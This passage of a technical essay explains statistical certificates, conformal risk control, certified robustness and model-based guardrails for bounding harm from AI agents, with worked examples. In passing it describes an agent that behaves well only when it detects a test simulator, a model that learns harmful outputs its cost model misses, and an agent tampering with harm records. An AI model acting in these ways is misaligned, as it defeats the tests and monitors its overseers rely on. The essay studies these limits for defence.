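$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05.$$

Three failures in 300 tasks give an upper limit of about 2.6% on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound, after a 1934 paper. It holds for any number of tests, whereas the textbook interval based on the normal distribution can be badly wrong. With no failures, for example, that interval has zero width and implies a failure rate of zero. A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, so rare harms are hard to rule out.

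The tests must also be independent. Suppose the agent always fails on one grid in ten and never fails on the others. Engineers who test it 100 times on each of three grids have a 73% chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials, and the formula would then wrongly give them a limit of 1%.

### Combining tasks and trials

The certificate from Schnitzer and colleagues allows for repeated trials in the same task. They define a policy's *safety* as the probability that its expected performance on a new task reaches the threshold $B$.

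Evaluators sample $n$ tasks and run the agent several times on each. This leaves two kinds of uncertainty, because they have seen only some of the possible tasks and can only estimate the agent's performance on each sampled task.

The first step is to compute a lower bound on performance in each sampled task, using a method that gives a false bound with probability at most $\beta$. When each trial is a success or a failure, the Clopper–Pearson method does this. If the agent in the corridor example succeeds in 774 of 1,000 trials and $\beta$ is 0.0001, the lower bound is about 0.72.

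Scores on a continuous scale need other methods. For scores between 0 and 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality subtracts a margin of 68 points from the average of 1,000 trials. An empirical Bernstein bound also uses the observed spread of the scores, and if their standard deviation is 50, its margin is about 30. With 100 trials, Hoeffding's margin is 215 and the Bernstein margin is 256, so the Bernstein bound needs more data to be the tighter of the two. In the experiments of Schnitzer and colleagues, it tended to give the tightest bounds when there were many trials per task.

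The second step is to count the tasks whose lower bound is below $B$. Call this number $k$. Write $\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)$ for the number of successes in $n$ independent attempts that each succeed with probability $p$. The theorem, slightly rearranged, gives the risk $\varepsilon$ as the solution of

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{Bin}(n-k,1-\beta)<K\big]+\Pr\big[\mathrm{Bin}(n,\varepsilon)\le n-K\big]=\frac{\delta}{n+1}.$$

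With confidence $1-\delta$, the agent then reaches $B$ on at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of new tasks.

The two terms on the left correspond to two ways the certificate can be wrong. In the first, fewer than $K$ of the $n-k$ lower bounds that passed are valid. If at least $K$ are valid, at least $K$ of the sampled tasks reach $B$, so at most $n-K$ fall short. The second term is the chance of at most $n-K$ shortfalls when the true risk is $\varepsilon$.

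The number $K$ allows for a few of the lower bounds being false. If evaluators required all 250 to hold with $\beta=0.0001$, the chance of at least one being false would be about 2.5%, which is too high for a certificate with 99% confidence. Evaluators have to fix $\beta$ before seeing the results, but they may try every $K$ afterward and keep the best, because the theorem divides the error allowance $\delta$ among the $n+1$ possible values of $K$.

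The table applies the theorem to 250 tasks at 99% confidence.

| Tasks with a lower bound below $B$ | $\beta$ | Best $K$ | Certified share of new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 248 | 94.1% |
| 0 | 0.00001 | 249 | 95.0% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 238 | 87.6% |

Reducing $\beta$ from 0.0001 to 0.00001 raises the certified share in this example but slightly lowers the bound in each task. In the corridor, the bound falls from 0.72 to about 0.71. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of roughly $\delta/n$. If evaluators knew the agent's exact performance in every sampled task, and all 250 reached $B$, they could certify 98.2%. The difference between that and 94.1% comes from estimating performance from trials and allowing a free choice of $K$.

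In the corridor test, Schnitzer and colleagues sampled 250 slip probabilities $p$ and ran 1,000 trials with each. The true safety is given by the formula $(1-p)^5$, and the values certified at 99% confidence were slightly below the true ones.

A trial has to end, but a deployed agent may run indefinitely. The theorem covers an endless task only if nothing after the trial can bring the agent's performance below the recorded score. Evaluators can ensure this by subtracting from the score the largest discounted loss that could follow the trial. If the agent can lose at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, they subtract about 0.05 after 50 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, they subtract about 60, so they would need much longer trials to make the deduction small.

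### How tight the certificates were

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments. In BridgeWorld, an agent crosses one of two slippery bridges. The chance of slipping varies between tasks, from 20% to 30% on the left bridge and from 0% to 20% on the right. In Cheetah and Walker, an agent learns to move a body whose mass and size vary. In Zones, a robot follows instructions about which coloured areas to reach or avoid, and in what order.

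The experiments used 200 tasks with 1,000 trials each in BridgeWorld, and between 50 and 200 tasks with 100 to 1,000 trials each in the other environments. To check the results, safety was measured separately from 10 million trajectories in each environment. The certificates were valid in all cases, and were tightest at thresholds that the agent nearly always reached. The check drew its tasks from the same distribution as the certificates, so it tests the calculation but not the assumption that future tasks will come from that distribution.

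The number of sampled tasks limits the share of new tasks that evaluators can certify, even for a perfect agent. With the settings in these experiments, they can use the theorem to certify at most about 80% of new tasks from 50 samples, 88% from 100 and 93% from 200. Running more trials in the same tasks can't raise these limits. To certify 99% of new tasks at the same confidence, evaluators would need more than 1,100 sampled tasks, even with a negligible $\beta$.

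An earlier method, published in 2025 by three of the same researchers, estimated the dynamics instead of the agent's performance. It put an interval around every transition probability and computed the worst case, much as a robust MDP does. Because it divides the error allowance among all the transitions, its bounds weaken as the environment grows. With the same number of tasks and trials on BridgeWorld, the new bounds were tighter. The older bounds became much looser on a larger grid. The older method also requires a finite set of states and a known structure, but it avoids the restriction on what happens after a trial ends.

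### The average and the next run

The certificate concerns average performance, so its guarantee for any single run is weaker. If a certificate with $B=0.8$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$ is correct, it guarantees only a $0.95\times0.8=76\%$ chance of success on the next run of a new task.

Schnitzer and colleagues argue that an average suits a warehouse robot, which can fail occasionally as long as it moves enough goods over time. They recommend a bound on the next run for a medical decision, where one failure may be unacceptable.

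Evaluators can get that bound by treating each new task and a single run in it as one draw. The ordinary binomial bound then applies, but only one run per task counts as independent, so this method could use only 250 of the corridor test's 250,000 runs.

### Choosing among many agents

Testing becomes less reliable when developers use the same data to choose an agent and to certify it. If they put 1,000 unsafe agents through a test that wrongly passes each with probability 5%, about 50 will pass. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) solves this by splitting the data. Its algorithm uses the first part to choose one candidate and the second part to test it. If the test can't establish safety with enough confidence, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

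The user supplies a measure $g$ of undesirable behaviour, where values above zero are unacceptable, and a permitted error rate $\delta$. The algorithm $a$, given data $D$, has to satisfy

$$\Pr\big[g(a(D))\le0\big]\ge1-\delta.$$

Such algorithms are called *Seldonian*, after a fictional character. In one test, an algorithm adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. A standard learning algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its payoff penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data.

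The guarantee limits how often the procedure releases an unsafe policy, not the share of released policies that are unsafe. If every candidate were unsafe, the procedure would rarely release one, but every policy it released would be unsafe.

Strict Seldonian algorithms tend to need too much data to be practical, according to *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017). Developers therefore often use "quasi-Seldonian" algorithms, which rely on approximations such as the normal distribution and meet the error limit only approximately.

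### Deciding when to abstain

Rejecting a whole agent is wasteful if only a few of its actions are dangerous. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for adjusting a setting $\lambda$, which controls how cautious a system is, so that the system's expected loss stays below a target $\alpha$. In an agent, $\lambda$ could determine how readily it abstains, with larger values making it more cautious.

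Evaluators collect $n$ calibration cases. For each case $i$, they work out the loss $L_i(\lambda)$, between 0 and 1, that the agent would incur at each setting. They then choose $\hat\lambda$, the least cautious setting that satisfies

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next case as if it had the largest possible loss.

To prove that this works, imagine evaluators who already know the losses in the next case. They choose $\lambda^*$, the least cautious setting that satisfies

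$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+L_{n+1}(\lambda)}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

Since $L_{n+1}(\lambda)$ is at most 1, every setting that passes the real rule also passes the imaginary one. The real setting is therefore at least as cautious, so $\hat\lambda\ge\lambda^*$. If extra caution never increases the loss, then $L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\le L_{n+1}(\lambda^*)$.

The last step uses *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the cases does not change their joint probability. The choice of $\lambda^*$ depends on the whole collection of $n+1$ cases but not on their order. Given that collection, the next case is equally likely to be any of its members, so its expected loss at $\lambda^*$ equals the average:

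$$\mathbb E[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)]\ \le\ \mathbb E[L_{n+1}(\lambda^*)]\ =\ \mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}L_i(\lambda^*)\right]\ \le\ \alpha.$$

Suppose the loss is 1 when the agent takes a harmful action and 0 otherwise, and the target is 5%. With 999 calibration cases, the rule allows up to 49 harmful actions. With fewer than 19, no setting passes and the agent has to use the most cautious one. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which applies the method to controllers built from written requirements, notes that the most cautious setting must meet the target in every case. An agent that can always abstain satisfies this condition if abstaining is harmless.

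The guarantee is an average over both the random choice of calibration data and the next case (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). An operator has only one calibration set, and the threshold it produces may have a true harm rate above the target. For example, an operator might calibrate on 99 independent cases with a target of 5%. If risk scores vary smoothly and there are enough harmful proposals for the target to affect the threshold, the true harm rate will be above 5% for about 44% of calibration sets and above 8% for about 9%.

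The same variation appears in experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues. They set a target of 10% for the share of polyp tissue that a medical imaging system missed, and calibrated the system on 1,000 images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded the target. An operator who wants assurance about one threshold can fix that threshold, test the system on fresh cases and compute a binomial bound.

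The proof also fails if more caution can increase the loss. For example, an agent that stops halfway through transferring power between two lines may do more damage than one that finishes. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then be close to the maximum, whatever the target.

One remedy for a non-monotone loss is to replace the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with making the average loss monotone, which gives a lower risk curve but lacks the same finite-sample correction. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into a part showing that monotone losses make the chosen setting stable and a part showing that stability controls the risk. Other stable methods could therefore have similar guarantees without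 monotone losses.

### A phone agent that asks before acting

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate mobile phones. The agent proposes an action, such as a tap or a swipe, and a model called the Guardian scores its risk between 0 and 1. If the score is below the calibrated threshold, the agent acts. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, chooses whether to ask the user, reconsider or abort. The loss is 1 if the agent carries out a harmful action, and 0 otherwise.

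Calibration on a held-out set of 1,075 actions, with a target of 5%, gave a threshold of 0.952. The table also includes results from Phone-Harm, a benchmark that Feng and colleagues built from 150 harmful and 150 harmless tasks.

| Test | Actions carried out | Harmful and carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out actions, calibrated threshold | 89.95% | 2.42% |
| Held-out actions, test of the Diagnostician | 93.30% | 5.67% |
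| Phone-Harm, harmful tasks | 79.80% | 4.37% |
| Phone-Harm, both halves | 89.69% | 2.19% |

The first result is further below the 5% target than theory would suggest. For independent cases and smoothly varying scores, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least $\alpha-2/(n+1)$, which would be about 4.8% with 1,075 calibration cases. The result may be lower because many actions shared the same score, or because the calibration cases were more dangerous than the test cases.

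The second result is above the target, even though the threshold was the same. The agent also carried out more actions, which suggests that the Diagnostician let through some that the Guardian had stopped. The theorem covers only the decision at the threshold, so a later component that can reverse that decision needs its own calibration.

Feng and colleagues describe the target as a limit on the share of autonomous actions that are harmful, but the theorem limits the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and carried out. An agent that carried out 10% of its proposals, half of them harmful, would still meet a 5% target. On the harmful Phone-Harm tasks, 5.34% of the actions CORA carried out were harmful, compared with 6.42% for AutoGLM, a phone agent without the safeguard. Harmful actions that were carried out made up a smaller share of all actions for AutoGLM (3.58%) than for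 CORA, but AutoGLM carried out only 44% of actions.

The system interrupted the user or agent on 19.23% of steps in harmful tasks and 0.42% of steps in harmless ones, so it interrupted much more often where this was useful. But the Phone-Harm results do not test the theorem, because people wrote those tasks separately from the calibration data and nothing makes the two sets exchangeable.

Consecutive actions in one task are also related. Feng and colleagues keep each task's actions together when they split the data, which prevents near-copies from appearing on both sides of the split. But the 1,075 actions are still related, so they aren't 1,075 independent cases.

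### Scoring the outcomes

All these methods need test cases that are independent, or at least exchangeable with the cases to come. Evaluators can often arrange this for current use by sampling real requests at random. Researchers have extended conformal methods to some kinds of distribution shift. They have also done this for PAC-Bayes control, a related approach that derives a bound while training the policy.

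The methods also need a loss that someone can score. Defenders of testing can argue that scoring outcomes is easier than writing down the true payoff. Thomas and colleagues note that a user only has to recognise undesirable behaviour, and doesn't need to know how often each policy would cause it. An engineer can inspect 300 finished changes to the grid software and mark the bad ones, even if she couldn't have written a rule to identify them beforehand.

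Errors in the scoring weaken the bound, however. If the engineer notices only half of all failures and marks none in 300 tasks, the limit on the true failure rate is 2% instead of 1%. If she never notices a certain kind of failure, the tests put no limit on how often it occurs. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

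Some of CORA's scoring has this weakness. Labels depend only on the current screen and the proposed action, so they can miss harm that develops over several steps. An automated judge, which Feng and colleagues checked against human labels, helps score the evaluation. For two of the three types of harm, the judge is instructed to allow an action when the evidence is insufficient. The loss also counts a misdirected message as heavily as an emptied bank account. Evaluators could use a graded loss, but they would have to decide how much worse one outcome is than another, which is much of the difficulty in specifying a payoff.

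When a learned scorer replaces people, the result depends on how accurate the scorer is. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the Seldonian method to language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They first train a cost model on people's judgements of which of two responses is more harmful. They then train the language model to be helpful while keeping its average cost low, and test that average on fresh prompts.

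The fresh prompts protect against a lucky sample but not against errors in the cost model. If training has taught the language model to write harmful responses that the cost model rates as harmless, those responses will pass the safety test too. Similarly, the coding agent whose software behaves well only when it detects the simulator could pass all 300 tests. The binomial calculation would be correct, but the 1% limit would apply only to failures in the simulator.

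## Proving safety relative to a model of the world

A proof can cover every case that a mathematical model allows, including cases no evaluator thought to test. This makes proofs attractive for rare harms and for agents that behave differently when tested. Some researchers therefore want a computer to check an agent, or each of its actions, against an explicit model of the world and a stated limit on harm. The resulting guarantee applies to the real world only to the extent that the model is accurate. The smallest models describe errors in a sensor reading, and the most ambitious proposals would model whole power grids.

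### Small errors in what the agent observes

Suppose a grid controller reads thousands of meters, some of which are slightly wrong or have been altered by an attacker. The designer fixes a *radius*, the largest total error to guard against. A certificate proves either that no error within the radius can change the agent's action, or that none can push its return below a stated value. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews several such methods and adds a new one.

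CARRL, a method from 2020, feeds a neural network an interval for each reading instead of a single number and computes the range of outputs each layer could produce. The agent takes the action whose estimated value has the highest lower limit. The intervals tend to widen from layer to layer, so the limits become loose in deep networks. The limits also apply only to the network's estimate of an action's value, which may be wrong even when the readings are accurate.

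CROP, published in 2022, uses random noise instead. Let $\tilde Q(s,a)$ be the estimated value of action $a$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged over many copies of the observation $s$ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging makes the value change gradually. If the observation moves by a distance $d$, then $\Phi^{-1}(\tilde Q)$ changes by at most $d/\sigma$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. On this scale the best action can fall by $d/\sigma$ while the runner-up rises by the same amount, and the choice can't change until they meet. The certified radius is therefore

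$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}\big(\tilde Q(s,a_1)\big)-\Phi^{-1}\big(\tilde Q(s,a_2)\big)\Big],$$

where $a_1$ is the best action and $a_2$ the runner-up.

If $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the two averaged values are 0.9 and 0.5, the radius is 0.064. A single faulty meter could be wrong by that much. But the radius limits the total error, so if 10,000 meters are all wrong by the same amount, each can be wrong by only 0.00064. Adding more noise increases $\sigma$ but also blurs the observation, which tends to bring the two values closer together.

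Returns are harder to certify than single actions because an error at one step changes the situation at the next. Kumar and colleagues (2021) set one error budget $\varepsilon$ for the whole run and let an adversary spend it as the run unfolds. They proved that the worst case is no worse than spending the entire budget on one coordinate at the first step. If the noisy agent reaches a given return with probability $p$ when nobody interferes, it still does so with probability at least

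$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\varepsilon/\sigma\big).$$

When $p$ is 0.9, a budget of $\sigma$ lowers the guaranteed probability to 61%, and a budget of $2\sigma$ lowers it to 24%. For a fixed budget, longer runs allow less error per step. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, a budget of $\sigma$ spread evenly allows an error of 0.01 per step over 100 steps and 0.001 per step over 10,000 steps.

CROP can get tighter bounds on return by searching through the action changes that errors could cause. If errors could produce either of two actions at each of 30 steps, there are more than a billion sequences to consider. ReCePS, a 2024 method, avoids this search by letting the adversary choose any distribution over runs within a fixed divergence of the undisturbed one. Optimizing over this larger set is a convex problem that a computer can solve efficiently, but the resulting bound is looser.

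Li and colleagues extend ReCePS to designers who care about bad luck as well as the average. They measure a return $X$ by its exponential utility,

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta X}\big],$$

where a more negative $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. If a policy earns 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, its average is 9. Its utility is 8.4 when $\beta=-0.1$ and 2.3 when $\beta=-1$. In tests on standard control problems and a machine-replacement task, policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than policies trained on the average, especially for large error budgets. Past a certain point, more risk aversion lowered the bounds because the policies became too conservative.

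The smoothing certificates apply only to the agent with noise added, so an operator who removes the noise loses the guarantee. All these methods also assume that the real state of the grid evolves as before and that only the agent's view of it is wrong. They can rule out failures caused by small meter errors, but not failures caused by a wrong payoff or a type of grid the agent has never encountered.

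### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proofs about an agent's effects on the world. The approach has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the agent affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks that the agent meets the specification according to the model, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

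Suppose a grid operator holds 10 units of reserve fuel. In the world model, the stock each day falls by one unit with probability 1/3 or rises by one unit with probability 2/3, and there is always room to store more. The specification requires the chance of ever running out to be below 1%.

The verifier can use the function $B(k)=2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the stock. It equals 1 when the stock is empty. Its expected value tomorrow is

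$$\tfrac23\,2^{-(k+1)}+\tfrac13\,2^{-(k-1)}=2^{-k},$$

the same as today. A non-negative quantity that doesn't rise in expectation can climb from a starting value $b$ to 1 with probability at most $b$. The chance of ever running out is therefore at most $2^{-10}$, or about 0.1%, however long the operator runs the grid. A short program can check this certificate, whoever or whatever found it. But if the stock really falls with probability 1/2, it will eventually run out with certainty, even though the proof contains no mistake.

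Dalrymple and colleagues want this kind of argument because tests can miss serious faults. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its public release. Engineers can also use models to support claims about failure rates too low to measure directly. Suppose two detectors each miss one dangerous command in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss only one command in a million. About 3,000 tests of each detector without a miss would support that figure with 90% confidence, whereas testing the pair directly would take about 2.3 million tests. Fewer tests are enough only because the misses are assumed to be independent, and that assumption fails if the same trick fools both detectors.

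The proposal allows different degrees of rigour. The strongest guarantee is a formal proof that the agent meets the specification for every input. A weaker one is a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation. Where neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of such a limit that converges as the verifier does more computation, though the estimate may be too low if the operator stops the computation early. The designer can also replace the single world model with a set of models or a probability distribution over them. In each case, the model should include every future effect that matters to the specification, which is the most demanding part of their definition.

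### Why a limit on harm may be easier to state

A specification only has to mark some outcomes as unacceptable, whereas a full payoff has to rank all outcomes, including every trade-off between cost and reliability. For the grid, the specification might require that the frequency stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz and that hospitals keep power. The agent could then optimise any proxy payoff within those limits. A mistake in the proxy would waste money, but it couldn't cause one of the listed harms as long as the model was right. Designers can also err on the safe side by forbidding some harmless states.

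Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a definition of harm needs an account of causation, and that neither is easy to formalise in general. Engineers can sometimes define harm for one setting, and they could use several definitions at once where they can't settle on one. But the list still leaves out some harms. For example, an agent that obeys the hospital rule could cut power to a patient who depends on a machine at home.

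### What critics doubt

Programmers have proved that seL4, the small core of an operating system, is correct. Critics of guaranteed safe AI rarely object to such formal proofs about software, and often want more of them, but they doubt that the method can extend far beyond software.

Critics argue that no model can describe a complicated environment well enough to support a proof. Supporters reply that a model must be accurate but need not be exact. It can give a range for an unknown quantity, as long as the range contains the true value. In the fuel example, the operator might know only that the daily chance of a fall is at most 0.4 and may vary from day to day. The function $B(k)=(2/3)^k$ then does not rise in expectation for any chance in that range, so the probability of running out from $k$ units is at most $(2/3)^k$. Meeting the 1% limit takes 12 units of fuel, instead of the 7 needed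 if the chance were known to be 1/3.

Critics answer that for most real systems, a range wide enough to be safe would be too wide to be useful. In the example, if the daily chance of a fall could be as high as 0.5, no amount of fuel would meet the limit. Supporters also cite a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that could beat many people, even though its designers approximated the contact between ball and rubber with just three extra springs. This shows that a simple model can be good enough for performance, but it is much weaker evidence that such a model can support a safety proof, because nobody certified how far the approximation could be from the truth.

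Supporters would add a monitor that compares incoming observations with the model and hands control to a simpler backup system when they differ. Every such proof depends on its model, and a monitor is a sensible way to check the model in use. Some critics see the monitor as an admission that the guarantee isn't a real one, which seems too harsh. But a monitor helps only if the observations start to differ from the model early enough for the backup to act.

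A frequent example of proving things about physical systems is a machine that makes DNA to order. Critics argue that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body. Supporters propose a much simpler check, which compares each protein the virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pairing lets the virus into a cell, it can't infect a person. The check remains a proposal. It would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work, and it would not stop somebody making a virus that kills crops.

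Proofs about long periods are hard too, because uncertainty builds up. One answer is to prove only that the backup system could still restore safety after the agent's next step or two, and to repeat the proof as the agent acts. A grid controller could then try an unfamiliar plan until the next step might put the grid in a state from which the backup couldn't restore safety.

**Writing useful specifications.** Critics ask how anyone could specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology. Supporters largely concede this case. They don't expect to prove that a chatbot is safe, and recommend such proofs for settings with well-understood science, such as power grids and supply chains. Critics object that supporters stress these narrow uses when defending the method's feasibility, but stress the dangers of general-purpose AI when arguing for its importance. The objection is fair against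 anyone who claims these proofs can make general-purpose agents safe. It has much less force against using them to verify a grid controller, although critics still ask for an example of a verified controller.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The best-funded attempt to answer that request, the Safeguarded AI programme, has changed direction. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, published the original plan in early 2024. The programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

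In an interview that ARIA (2025) published in November, the director of its Safeguarded AI programme describes halting the selection of a team for the programme's machine-learning part. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists that part as cancelled. In *Safeguarded AI*, programme director Nora Ammann (2026) sets out a new plan that moves £18 million from the cancelled part to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann explains the change by saying that frontier AI has advanced faster than the programme expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027.

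The tools should let many AI agents write models and proofs in parallel. Neural networks could search for certificates like $B(k)$ in systems too complicated for people to search by hand, while a small trusted checker confirms each result. One planned type of specification limits the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, which is a direct bound on exposure. Ammann expects that as proof search becomes automatic, trust in the results will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will have to audit those most carefully.

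There is no evidence yet that this works on a real grid. Ammann describes grid balancing as a use that would become possible if the programme succeeds, and in May 2026 the programme still had money to allocate for applications. She cites HACMS, an earlier project by DARPA, the American defence research agency, as evidence that verified components are possible in principle.

### Learning the model and bounding the harm

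Writing a world model by hand is slow, and its writers may choose the wrong one. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead keep many possible models, called theories, and learn from data how plausible each one is. Before the agent acts, a guardrail computes an upper limit on the probability of harm and rejects the action if the limit is too high.

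They compare this to a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is correct. If the members vote, the one with the correct theory may be outvoted. Acting on the most pessimistic member's estimate would be safe but could block nearly everything. They compromise by looking for a theory that is both pessimistic and plausible.

**Weighing the theories.** Each theory $\tau$ starts with a prior weight $P(\tau)$. After data $D$ arrive, Bayes' rule gives its posterior weight,

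$$P(\tau\mid D)\ \propto\ P(\tau)\prod_{z\in D}P_\tau(z),$$

where $P_\tau(z)$ is the probability of observation $z$ under the theory. Suppose the coding agent wants to reroute power, and three theories remain:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line is sound | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Line is ageing | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.027 |
| Line has a hidden fault | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.010 |

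The average probability of harm is the sum of the products, 4.6%. An agent that accepted an average risk of up to 5% would go ahead, even though harm is certain if there is a hidden fault.

**Independent data.** When the observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues choose the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product and use its probability of harm, here 0.30. The proof is short. With enough data, the true theory $\tau^*$ almost surely ends up with the largest posterior weight and keeps it. Write $h(\tau)$ for the probability of harm under $\tau$. Since $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product,

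$$P(\tilde\tau\mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau)\ \ge\ P(\tau^*\mid D)\,h(\tau^*).$$

The weight of $\tilde\tau$ is no larger than the weight of $\tau^*$, so $h(\tilde\tau)$ must be at least $h(\tau^*)$. The chosen theory therefore never understates the risk from then on. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed to reach that point. If the line in the example has a hidden fault, the rule still reports 0.30 when the true value is 1.00, and correcting it would take more data.

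**Data from an acting agent.** An agent's own experience is not independent, because what it observes depends on what it did before. The true theory may then never come to dominate. Bengio and colleagues prove a weaker fact, that its weight is unlikely to collapse. If the theory is true, the expected value of $1/P(\tau^*\mid D)$ never rises as data arrive. The argument that bounded the fuel reserve applies again, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

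$$P(\tau^*\mid D)\ \ge\ \delta\,P(\tau^*)\quad\text{at every step}.$$

If the true theory started with a weight of 0.2, for example, there is a 95% chance that its weight never falls below 0.01.

The guardrail can therefore keep a shortlist that almost certainly includes the truth. It goes through the theories from most to least plausible and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the running total, counting that theory's own weight. If $\alpha<\delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory is on the list at every step, and

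$$h(\tau^*)\ \le\ \max_{\tau\,\in\,\text{shortlist}}h(\tau).$$

In the table, $\alpha=0.05$ keeps the two most plausible theories and gives a limit of 0.30. A designer who wants 95% confidence and believes the true theory began with a weight of 0.2 needs $\alpha$ below 0.01. All three theories then stay on the shortlist, the limit rises to 1.00 and the guardrail blocks the action. A simpler theorem in the same paper uses no shortlist and divides the largest product by $\delta P(\tau^*)$. The result here is $0.027/0.01=2.7$, which is vacuous because it exceeds 1.

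### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a toy bandit problem with ten possible actions. A hidden ten-bit string determines the average reward of each action, and all 1,024 possible strings are equally likely at the start. If a reward exceeds a set threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Seeking high rewards therefore leads the agent towards danger, much as the pursuit of profit might. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps for each guardrail.

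One guardrail, included for comparison, used the true theory. With a low limit on risk, it prevented nearly all explosions, but with a limit of 10% per action, many episodes still ended in one. A 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of an explosion. Keeping the risk over the whole episode to 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per action. A guardrail that checks actions one at a time therefore needs a per-action limit far below the total risk its users would accept.

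The shortlist guardrail's performance depended heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often exploded. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average over theories. With 1,024 equally likely strings, the theorem gives 95% confidence only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.00005, and it gives no guarantee once $\alpha$ reaches about 0.001. The theorem may therefore not cover the settings that let the agent do useful work.

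The guardrail overestimated risk more often than the theorem requires, but most of the overestimates were for safer actions, where they were least useful. When $\alpha$ was large, it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of harm.

### If the true theory is missing

Both main theorems assume that the true theory has a prior weight above zero. The bandit meets this condition by design, but nobody can confirm it outside a toy problem, and wrongly assuming it can be serious. Suppose two power lines each fail on 1% of days, and every theory in the set treats the failures as independent. If storms cause all the failures by knocking out both lines at once, the lines fail together on 1% of days. The best-fitting theory has the right failure rate for each line but predicts that both will fail on only one day in 10,000, so it understates the risk by a factor of 100. More data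 would only increase the weight the guardrail gives that theory, because no theory in the set allows for storms.

A designer can reduce this danger by including more theories, but each one then gets less weight. The prior from Solomonoff induction, for example, includes every computable theory. If the true world takes 1,000 bits to describe, the true theory starts with a weight of about $2^{-1000}$, so 95% confidence requires $\alpha$ to be below about $0.05\times2^{-1000}$. An $\alpha$ that small makes the shortlist so long that it will include strange theories under which some harmless action causes a disaster. Pessimistic agents deliberately use such theories to decide when to call a mentor, but a guardrail with no mentor can only refuse the action. To choose $\alpha$, the designer also has to know a lower limit on the true theory's starting weight.

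Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour. They also hope for bounds that need only partial theories, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong, rather than one complete and correct model of everything.

The wide shortlist does help when an agent could tamper with the record of harm. One theory might define harm as what actually happened, and another as what the monitoring system recorded. As long as the system works, no data can distinguish the two, so a small enough $\alpha$ keeps both on the list. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. Ordinary learning wouldn't provide this protection, because both theories fit the records equally well.

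Another obstacle is that nobody can calculate exact weights for a realistic set of theories, so Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to estimate them. The theorems don't cover errors in those estimates, and an agent could exploit those errors just as it exploits errors in a proxy payoff.

### Safety cases

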